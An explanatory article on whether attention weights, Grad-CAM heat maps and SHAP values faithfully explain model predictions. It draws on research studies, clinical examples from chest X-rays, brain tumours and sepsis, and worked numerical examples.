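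"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests whether the models need attention at all, by comparing their F1 scores with those of versions that give every position the same weight. F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. With equal weights, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the news tasks. The paper leaves both news-related tasks out of its later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

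They then retrained the model from eight random starting points. On short film-review sentences, the weights stayed much the same. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot even though nobody was trying to change them. This makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

In a third test, they gave ready-made weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights carry information about which words matter, they should help this model too. The table gives its F1 scores.

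| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent model's weights are not arbitrary. But this test shows only that the highlighted words are useful for the task in general, not that the recurrent model relied on them for a particular patient.

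The adversary in the last row is a model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to match the original model's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. Those weights were a poor guide on every task except anaemia, where they had stayed closer to the original's.

On the diabetes task, a milder version of the adversary matched the original's F1 of 0.775, although its weights differed from the original's by 0.41 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (no overlap). Increasing the difference to 0.65 lowered F1 to 0.690. On full film reviews, the adversary could reach a difference of 0.62 with no loss of performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace considerably exaggerated how easy attention is to manipulate, but that their own results should still make anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation in the weights cautious. More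 generally, developers can train a model to show misleading weights with little change in its predictions.

Later work questioned the correlation test that both sides had accepted. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts that Neely and colleagues objected to such tests in 2021 because they assume that the method attention is compared with is nearly ideal. Neely and colleagues also found little agreement among a range of methods. Serrano and Smith's 2019 test avoids that objection because it measures changes in the prediction itself. They found it easier to flip a model's decision by removing the features with high gradient importance than by removing those with high attention weights.

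Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, help explain why the evidence is mixed. They tested whether the hidden states with the highest weights also carry the most information about the output. For recurrent encoders with the scoring formula given above, the rankings by weight and by information matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.92. The match was poor when the weights were close together, so a map with many similar shades deserves little trust. Wen and colleagues stress that their results for hidden states do not extend to the input words. They also calculated the information across whole test sets, so their results cannot confirm the heat map for any one patient.

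### One patient, a thousand trained models

Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *When Attention Fails*, ran a much larger version of the random-start test on clinical time series (repeated measurements of a patient over time). They trained 1,000 variants of an attention-based recurrent model, each from different random starting values. The models predicted death and grouped patients by severity.

For the same patient, the attention weights differed significantly from one variant to another. Yadav and Subbian inspected the weights visually and found that the models did not consistently weight the same measurements at the same times. They took this to call into question the faithfulness of the explanations as well as their consistency, and concluded that attention is unreliable for explaining clinical decisions based on such data.

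The consistency result is a serious problem for hospitals. If a vendor retrains a model and the highlighted measurements change, staff cannot tell whether the change is due to the patient's condition, the model's method or chance. The result also makes it unwise to treat the highlights as facts about the illness.

Differences between variants' weights are weaker evidence that the weights are unfaithful, since faithful explanations should differ between variants that rely on different measurements. Showing unfaithfulness requires checking whether a single variant's predictions depend on the measurements its own weights highlight. This is hard to do well with clinical time series. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) reports that gradient methods and methods that hide or shuffle measurements often struggle with such data too, partly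 because what the model has to predict changes over time.

### Attention in transformers

The recurrent models in this debate had one attention layer and one set of weights per prediction. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, repeats the averaging in every layer, and each layer has several "heads" that do it in parallel with their own weights. A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 tables of weights for a single text, and somebody has to choose which to show or how to combine them.

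Showing only the last layer is risky because the earlier layers have already moved information between positions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a common remedy called attention rollout. For each layer it takes the table of weights A, averages it with a table I in which every position keeps all its own information, and multiplies the results across the layers:

rollout = product over all layers of (A + I) / 2

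Suppose a text has two words and the model makes its prediction from the first position. In layer 1, each word gives all its attention weight to the other. In layer 2, the first word gives all its weight to itself. A map of the last layer would assign 100% to the first word. Rollout assigns 50% to each word, because half of what the first position holds after layer 1 came from the second word.

That half is assumed in the formula rather than measured in the model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) accordingly describes rollout as empirically motivated but without theoretical justification. Rollout also ignores which class the model is predicting, as *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) explains. This was acceptable in that study because each photograph showed a single labelled object. But a discharge summary usually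 covers several conditions, and if one model predicts both diabetes and anaemia from it, rollout gives the same map for both.

Results for rollout vary with the data. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested it on a small image transformer, using a deletion test in which lower scores are better. On one dataset, rollout scored 0.221 and a random map scored 0.480. On another, rollout still did better than the last layer's weights alone but worse than a method that doesn't use attention.

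Newer methods multiply each weight by its gradient, the rate at which the predicted class's score changes as the weight increases. In the three-position example, the gradient is the hidden value, so the third set of weights (0.1, 0.1 and 0.8) would become 0.09, 0.09 and 0.08, and the last position would no longer look dominant. The gradient also supplies the missing sign, because a negative hidden value would give a negative result. Some methods later discard the negative values, which removes that information from the map.

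In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that gradient-weighted attention worked well on hospital data. They trained three kinds of model to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Two of the three kinds used attention, so the method could be tested on six combinations of model and task. They combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency into one measure and used it to compare six explanation methods with random importance scores. Gradient-weighted attention beat the random scores in all six combinations. It beat integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, in four of the six, and was about 15 times faster. Its clearest failure was on length of stay, with a transformer that got only 24% of cases right, compared with about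 58% for the other models.

These results suggest that attention can sometimes help explain predictions. They don't support using ordinary heat maps of raw attention weights, which the study didn't test. Its score also relies on removing features, so the models may have been reacting to unfamiliar inputs. Fan and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to clinical notes or medical images.

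## Heat maps on medical images

Many of the "attention maps" that researchers show to radiologists contain no attention weights. *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism* describes a model that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The model has an attention mechanism, but its heat maps come from gradients. The paper still calls them attention maps when reporting neuroradiologists' ratings of their quality. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* uses gradients to show the "attention" of a ResNet, a type of network that normally has no attention layers, and compares these maps with a transformer's real attention maps. A radiologist judged that 37 of 150 ResNet maps highlighted the right slice of the scan and none pointed to the core of the lesion.

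Most heat maps on medical images, also called saliency maps, are gradient-based, and Grad-CAM is a common way to make them. Attention weights are part of the calculation that produces the prediction, whereas a gradient-based map is computed afterwards to explain it. The experiments on attention in the previous section therefore provide little evidence about these maps.

### How Grad-CAM makes a map

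Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed the method for convolutional networks, which apply many small filters to an image. Each filter responds to one visual pattern and produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly that pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM usually works with the grids from the last convolutional layer, A¹, A² and so on:

- Choose a class, such as pneumonia, and take the model's score y for it before the conversion to a probability.
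- Calculate how much y would change with a tiny increase in each number in each grid. These are the gradients.
- Average the gradients over the Z cells of each grid to get its weight: αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ
- Multiply each grid by its weight, add the grids together and replace negative results with zero: map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)
- Enlarge the result to the size of the image and colour it.

Suppose a network has two grids of four cells, with weights of 1 and −1:

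| | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid 1 (weight 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grid 2 (weight −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM map | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The upper right counted against the diagnosis, but on the finished map it looks the same as the two regions that had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values to show only support for the chosen class.

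The map is coarse because the last layer's grids are only 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used. If software stretches such a grid over an X-ray of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, each cell covers a square about 143 pixels wide. On a film 40 cm across, that is nearly 3 cm, about the largest size that radiologists still call a nodule. Stretching the grid also smooths the edges between cells, so the coloured patch can look like the outline of something in the body. Each cell also contains information from a wider area of the image than the square it covers, much as a hidden state in a text classifier contains information from neighbouring words.

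Some networks average each grid as the last step before the class score. In these networks, the weighted sum, before its negative values are removed, adds up to the class score apart from a constant (here 3 − 1 = 2). This is a point in Grad-CAM's favour, since the map correctly describes the last layer's arithmetic. But Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that the map therefore only rearranges the score and is not independent evidence for the decision.

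### Scrambling the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the model-randomisation test, which checks whether heat maps depend on what a model has learned. They made a map from a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and made a new map at each stage. If the fully randomised network, which has lost everything it learned, still produces almost the same map, the original map cannot reflect what the model learned.

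Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed. Guided Backprop sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map. Both methods produce sharp, detailed pictures that closely resemble the output of an edge filter.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer bore any relation to the original. Someone judging by eye could easily miss the change. The method multiplies gradients by the image's own pixel values, so the picture remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless.

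Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. They give the example of a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a method produces the same map for that model as for one trained on the real diagnoses, it isn't explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The results of the randomisation test are less stable than this suggests. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, repeated it on two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and one for pneumonia:

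| Method | Adebayo and colleagues | Arun and colleagues, pneumothorax | Arun and colleagues, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | pass | fail | pass |
| Grad-CAM | pass | pass | pass |
| Guided Backprop | fail | pass | pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fail | pass | pass |
| Integrated gradients | mixed | fail | fail |

Part of the difference may come from how Arun and colleagues defined a pass. The scrambled model's map had to differ from the original at least as much as the maps of two randomly chosen patients differ from each other. Chest X-rays look much more alike than everyday photographs, so this may be an easy standard for some methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also found that the test's result depends on the data. Both plain gradients and Guided Backprop passed on its images, which each contained several objects, only one of which determined the label.

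The test is still useful for rejecting a method on a particular model and dataset, though passing it is a low bar.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Researchers often check heat maps against outlines or boxes that radiologists drew around a finding. Arun and colleagues compared eight methods this way. They scored each map by treating every pixel as a prediction of whether it belongs to the finding, with 1 as a perfect score. As a control, they averaged all the experts' outlines from the training and validation images and used that average for every patient.

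| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring heat-map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Highest-scoring heat-map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Same average outline for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions, did significantly better than the average outline, which ignores the patient's X-ray. But XRAI failed the randomisation test on both datasets. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network specifically to locate findings.

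*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) added a comparison with human performance. Two radiologists drew reference outlines around ten kinds of finding on X-rays from Stanford, and a separate group of radiologists did the same to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods tested. The highest point on its maps fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the points the second group chose. The gap was 65.9% for lung lesions, and the maps did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. When measured by overlap with the reference outlines, Grad-CAM did better than the second group on two findings, consolidation and atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung).

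Heat maps from newer models still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai and colleagues used 520 findings from the same benchmark. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the finding's outline in 57.5% of cases with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

A hospital can't tell from a poor score whether the model, the map or both are at fault. As Saporta and colleagues explain, the map may correctly show that the model is using the wrong part of the image, or it may be wrong about a model that is using the right part. In the second case, the hospital could reject a good model because of a bad explanation. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

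### Brain tumours with a known answer

Researchers can get round this problem by building data in which they know what the model uses. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, tested 16 heat-map methods on brain tumour grading. Each patient has four types of MRI scan, and doctors do not give them equal weight. One neurosurgeon reported spending 90% of the time on a single type, T1C.

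For part of the study, the researchers generated artificial tumours, round for low grade and irregular for high grade. The tumour's shape always matched the correct grade on the T1C scan, matched it 70% of the time on another scan, and gave no information on the other two. The researchers confirmed that the trained model relied on T1C, so a faithful map should have put its weight on the tumour in that scan. The best method, Guided Backprop, put an average of 49% of its T1C weight there, and Grad-CAM came last with 2%.

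Guided Backprop came first, which is odd because it failed Adebayo and colleagues' test. It may have done well because it favours edges, and the edge of the tumour distinguished the two grades. Grad-CAM was at a disadvantage because it produced one coarse map for all four scans. Its low score is a good reason not to use it for this task, but not evidence that it does as badly on a single X-ray.

The model graded about 88% of real patients' tumours correctly. Jin and colleagues scored how well each map matched the important tumour regions. For every method, the scores for right and wrong predictions overlapped heavily. Some differences between the two were statistically significant but too small for a doctor to notice reliably. Six neurosurgeons also rated the maps, and they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance.

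### A location is not a reason

Suppose a classifier labels a chest image as pneumonia and the map colours the lower right lung. The patient may have pneumonia there, or the model may have misclassified a collapsed area of lung or responded to a wire in the same place. All three cases can produce the same map. The map shows only the location, so the radiologist has to infer the reason from what is there. Cinà and colleagues' highlighted kidney has the same problem. A sharper map would not solve it, because a perfect outline of the collapsed area would still accompany a wrong diagnosis.

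Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, audited 1,528 maps from three classifiers. When a classifier predicted the wrong disease, its map often highlighted a real abnormality, more often than chance would explain. The researchers classed 51.4% of one transformer's missed findings as "attentive", meaning that the map highlighted the finding although the model did not report it. These included every enlarged heart it missed. Zain and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat overlap with an expert's box as evidence of a correct diagnosis. They used one public dataset, one main explanation method and fairly rough boxes, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but a few such cases would be enough to support their conclusion.

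A sensible-looking map could still be useful if it indicated that a diagnosis was more likely to be correct. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on X-rays from the hospital where their models were trained, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. For every finding a model reported, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. They calculated how often a correct report had a more concentrated map than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For the convolutional network, the result was 0.484 at the original hospital, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The model's confidence scored higher on the same measure in all three places, at 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685.

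The relationship changed direction between hospitals. At the original hospital, predictions whose maps concentrated more on the chest were slightly more often wrong once the researchers had allowed for confidence, while in Hanoi they were more often right. Adding the maps to a confidence-based error detector tuned at the original hospital therefore made it perform worse in Hanoi. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, and a radiologist would judge a map in more detail, but Jin and colleagues used tumour outlines and reached much the same conclusion.

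Researchers can show that a region matters to the model only by changing that region and running the model again. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) limits its benchmark to cases where editing the region an expert marked is shown to change the model's answer. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) covers an X-ray one patch at a time, 256 times per case, and compares the map with radiologists' outlines and with control boxes placed elsewhere. Every vision-language model (one that takes images and text) failed at least one of these three checks. The ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three, which is some of the better evidence that their maps can show the right location.

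Such tests have the usual problem of giving the model unfamiliar inputs. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists other choices that affect the results: the size of the patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the true one. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on a test of how well the model's prediction holds up when only the highlighted parts of a chest X-ray remain, while a random mask scored 0.683. The researchers urged caution about the test, partly because Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused. The test may well be flawed, but the maps' focused appearance isn't evidence that it is.

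### Finding shortcuts

Heat maps are most convincing when they expose a shortcut, a cue that accompanies a disease in the training data without being a sign of it. Hospitals often place a lettered marker on an X-ray to show left and right. If one hospital has both a distinctive marker and many pneumonia patients, a classifier trained on several hospitals' films could learn to associate the marker with pneumonia. A developer would immediately suspect this if the map's brightest patch were in the corner of the film, outside the body, and could then cover the marker and run the model again to check. Saporta and colleagues describe this kind of warning as the original purpose of heat maps, and Selvaraju and colleagues list finding dataset bias among Grad-CAM's uses.

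Reliance on medical tubes is harder to detect in this way. Doctors treat many cases of pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, so a tube on the X-ray implies the diagnosis. Arun and colleagues note that much of the tube may lie outside the region experts outline. If a classifier relies on the tube, a faithful map would then get a poor localisation score even though it exposes a serious fault. But where the tube crosses the trapped air, a coarse map covers both, and the radiologist will probably assume that the model found the air. A classifier that relies on the tube could miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

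Other shortcuts are spread across the whole image, so a heat map of any one region can't identify them. For example, Arun and colleagues mention that low lung volumes and the look of a portable X-ray suggest a patient who is already in hospital, which may make pneumonia more likely.

Finding one shortcut therefore doesn't show that there are no others. A map could rule them out only if it marked every region that substantially influences the output, which is part of what *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* requires of a faithful map. Grad-CAM discards negative influences, blurs small objects into their surroundings and covers only one image at a time. If a developer crops out the markers and retrains the classifier, it may rely on another cue instead.

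Heat maps can look sound even when a model fails at a new hospital, as happened with Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network. At every site, more than 97% of the maps for reported findings were at least as concentrated on the chest as an evenly coloured image would be, so a developer checking for colour outside the body would have found little to worry about. Yet the model detected 42.4% of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) at the original hospital and only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked patients with oedema above most others, but the cutoff chosen at the original hospital no longer worked, and a heat map contains no information about the cutoff.

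## How SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs

Blood tests and school records contain no image to colour, so developers often chart SHAP values instead, as Haas and colleagues did for heart failure. Each feature's SHAP value is its share of the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction. The calculation comes from game theory, where it is used to decide how to share money.

### Dividing a joint gain

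*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Shapley value with the example of a company that knows what profit every possible group of its employees would make and wants to pay each person for their contribution. That contribution depends on who else is at work, since a salesperson adds nothing if nobody makes the product. Lloyd Shapley's solution, from 1953 (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*), is to imagine the employees arriving one at a time, record how much the profit rises as each person arrives, and average each person's rises over every possible order of arrival.

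For n players, the share of player i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the gain a group S makes, |S| is the number of players in it, and the sum runs over every group that leaves out player i. The last bracket is what player i adds to S. The fraction is the proportion of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before player i.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, list four properties of this rule, and no other rule has all four:

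- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain, so Σφᵢ = v(N), where N is the group of all players.
- Symmetry: two players who always add the same amount get the same share. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0.
- Linearity: if the players take part in two games, their shares of the combined gain are the sums of their shares in each, so φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

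### From players to features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied this rule to predictions under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The features are the players, and the gain v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are taken from the case, minus the reference prediction, which uses none of the case's features.

In the invented early-warning system, Model 1 scores a student as 10 + 40 × (A × B) + 20 × C, where A is missed lessons, B is late work and C is fee support. The flagged student has all three and scores 70. The reference input is a student with "no" for everything, who scores 10. The table shows how many points each feature adds when we start from the reference student and switch the features to "yes" one at a time.

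| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Missed lessons and late work earn their 40 points only together, so whichever comes later gets all of them. Each comes later in half of the orders, which is why each averages 20. The three values add up to 60, or 70 minus 10. (Model 2 gives the same three values.)

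The formula gives the same answer without listing the orders. For A, the groups to consider are the empty group, B, C, and B with C. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and A adds 0, 40, 0 and 40 points to them, so A's share is 40/6 + 40/3 = 20 points.

### Reference inputs

The values change if the same student is compared with somebody else:

| Reference student | Reference score | A | B | C |
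|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" for everything | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Only misses lessons | 10 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Only hands in work late | 10 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Only gets fee support | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Compared with a student who only misses lessons, A receives zero because both students miss lessons. All the rows are correct, because a SHAP value depends on the reference used to calculate it. A chart that doesn't name its reference therefore omits information readers need to interpret the values.

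Most SHAP charts use a whole data set as the reference. Merrick and Taly prove that, for the usual ways of drawing reference values, each input's SHAP value is the average of the values it would get against each reference case separately. If half of the reference students answer "no" to everything and the other half miss lessons but answer "no" to everything else, A receives 10, B 30 and C 20.

This averaging can make an influential feature look minor. Fee support adds 20 points to the flagged student's score relative to a student who doesn't get it, and nothing relative to one who does. If 90% of the reference students get it, only one comparison in ten shows a difference, so its SHAP value is 2. At a school where only 10% get it, the value would be 18 for the same student, model and score. A teacher who reads "fee support: +2" could easily conclude that the model hardly uses it.

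Positive and negative values can also cancel out when they are averaged. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour. The time of day had an average value of only 3 rentals, although it had the largest value of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

They recommend choosing reference cases to fit the question. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the useful comparison is with essays that got an A−, the next grade up. They also examined a rejected loan application with a predicted default risk of 0.28. Compared with all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and debt ratio each received a value of 0.00. Compared with accepted applications only, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 respectively. The second set of values is the one an applicant needs to see what separates them from successful applicants.

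Using zero as the baseline for every feature is simple but can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe two equivalent models that differ only in how they code gender. Being male receives a value of 0 if "male" is coded as 0, but −10 if it is coded as 1. In medicine, they suggest comparing an older man's risk of death with that of other older men. His age will then probably receive a much smaller value than in a comparison with all adults, so more of the explanation will concern whatever is unusual about him.

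### Filling in missing features

With a data set as the reference, the software must choose values for the features it treats as missing. There are two common ways to do this:

- Independent: v(S) is based on E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The software keeps the known features and draws the others from all the reference cases, whatever the known values are.
- Conditional: v(S) is based on E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The software draws the missing features only from cases that match the known ones.

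Here f is the model, E means the average, x is the case being explained and X is a randomly drawn case. Researchers also call the independent version "marginal" or "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". If a patient's known weight is 120 kg, the independent version may combine it with the body mass index of a very thin person, whereas the conditional version uses only values that occur with that weight.

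Merrick and Taly show the difference with a removal company's hiring model. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. No woman in the data lifts well. The model gives every man a score of 1 and every woman 0, so the average score is 0.9. For a man who lifts well, there is a gap of 0.1 to divide:

| Known features | Average score, independent | Average score, conditional |
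|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Male | 1 | 1 |
| Lifts well | 0.9 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The independent version assigns 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting ability. The conditional version assigns 0.05 to each, because everyone in the data who lifts well is a man and therefore scores 1. Merrick and Taly object that this equal split hides the discrimination, since the model ignores lifting ability.

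The weakness of the independent version is that it can run the model on inputs unlike any in the data. To get the 0.9 in the third row, it uses women who lift well, and the data contain none. This simple rule handles them predictably, but a trained model may not, and deletion tests have the same problem with unfamiliar inputs. The 2024 paper *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* gives an example with two correlated features in which some of the points the calculation needs lie well outside the training data.

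*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between the independent and conditional versions of SHAP depends on the purpose. The independent version is "true to the model" because it credits only features the model uses, while the conditional version is "true to the data" because it shares credit among features that carry the same information. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without giving it body mass index. The conditional version still gave body mass index some of the credit because it is correlated with features the model used.

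This can help an auditor. If a bank removes a protected characteristic from its data, the model may still rely on substitutes for it, and conditional values can reveal the connection. In the hiring example, however, conditional values understate the direct use of a protected characteristic, so an auditor may need both versions.

The paper supports each version with an experiment. For a model of loan defaults, the researchers replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the features that had the highest SHAP values. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when they ranked the features by the independent version. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the independent SHAP value is the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the amount that the replacement removes.

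The paper's example for the conditional version is a simulation in which 40 of 1,000 genes determined patients' responses to a drug. The model was a lasso, a regression that tends to keep a few genes from each correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values found more of the 40 genes than independent values did. This is useful to a biologist, who wants to understand the disease rather than one particular regression. But a doctor or teacher who asks why a model flagged someone is asking about the model, and the paper recommends the independent version for most questions of that kind.

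*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) regards the drawbacks of both versions as serious. The conditional version needs an additional model of how the features relate to one another, and that model can be wrong. Looking for matching cases instead rarely works because few cases share exactly the same values. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of height, since very few people are exactly 5.879 feet tall.

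### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

A model with 20 features has more than a million possible groups of them. Lundberg and Lee therefore introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates the values from a sample of groups and works with any model:

- Choose a sample of groups of features.
- For each group, keep those features at the patient's values, fill in the others from reference cases, and average the model's outputs.
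- Fit an additive formula, φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ, to those averages by weighted regression. Each z is 1 if the feature is in the group and 0 if not.
- Read off the coefficients φ₁ to φₙ as the SHAP values.

A group of s features out of n has the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of groups of that size. With ten features, a group of one has a weight of 0.1 and a group of five has a weight of about 0.0014. Very small and very large groups get the most weight, probably because they show most clearly what one feature does alone or what happens when only one is missing. The regression must also match the reference prediction and the actual prediction exactly.

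The regression on all eight groups in Model 1, with the all-"no" student as reference, gives 10 + 20A + 20B + 20C. The three coefficients of 20 are the correct SHAP values, although the formula gives 30 points to a student who only misses lessons, while the model gives that student 10.

KernelSHAP makes three approximations. First, it usually examines only some of the groups, so a second run can give slightly different values. Second, it uses a limited number of reference cases. With 100 of them, Merrick and Taly calculated a 95% confidence interval of −36 to 15 for the time of day in the bicycle example, so they could not tell whether it raised or lowered the prediction. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. Third, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally but then assumed that the features were independent to make the calculation practical, so standard KernelSHAP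 produces the independent version.

TreeSHAP works only for models built from decision trees, such as random forests, but is much faster. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) report in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* that it explained a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. The method follows a patient's case down each tree, taking the branch that fits the patient when the feature is known. When the feature is missing, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. It tracks all the groups of features together instead of running the model separately for each. Because of linearity, it can process each tree separately and add up the results.

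The researchers' example is a tree that gives a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and about 0 to everyone else. A quarter of the cases have both symptoms, a quarter have only fever, a quarter have only cough and a quarter have neither, so the average risk is 20. If only fever is known, half of the matching cases also have a cough, so the expected risk is 40. For a patient with both symptoms, fever therefore adds 20 if it is considered first and 40 if it is considered second, an average of 30, and cough gets the same. When the researchers showed this tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points between the average and this patient's risk, an equal split was the most common answer. That is modest evidence that people find the rule fair, but the participants could see the whole tree, which a doctor reading a SHAP chart cannot.

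*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes such calculations as exact. The arithmetic is exact, but the result still depends on how the software fills in missing features. The method described above uses the training counts stored in the tree, and Chen, Covert and colleagues class it as a biased estimate of the conditional version. For instance, if the tree splits on fever first and only cough is known, the method uses the share of all patients with fever, although patients with a cough may have fever more often. Another form of TreeSHAP uses a separate reference data set and calculates the independent version without random error. Readers of a report that says only "we used TreeSHAP" cannot tell which form produced the values.

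### Reading a SHAP chart

A waterfall plot starts at the reference prediction, usually the average, and has one bar for each feature. Features that raise the prediction normally have red bars pointing right, and those that lower it have blue bars pointing left. Each bar starts where the previous one ended, and the last ends at the prediction for the patient or student. For the flagged student, the plot would start at 10 and rise to 70 in three bars of 20 each. A force plot puts the same bars on a single line, with the red and blue ones meeting at the prediction.

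The numbers on many clinical charts are neither percentages nor points. They are log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the change in risk depends on the starting point:

| Log-odds before | Log-odds after a bar of +1 | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2 | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% | 73.1% |
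| 3 | 4 | 95.3% | 98.2% |

In *Development and validation of a prognostic prediction model for elderly patients*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this scale for a model that predicts death within 28 days in patients with sepsis and acute kidney injury. In one low-risk patient, a high blood oxygen level had a SHAP value of −1.3, which multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 0.27. This would reduce a predicted risk of 50% to about 21%, or one of 10% to about 3%.

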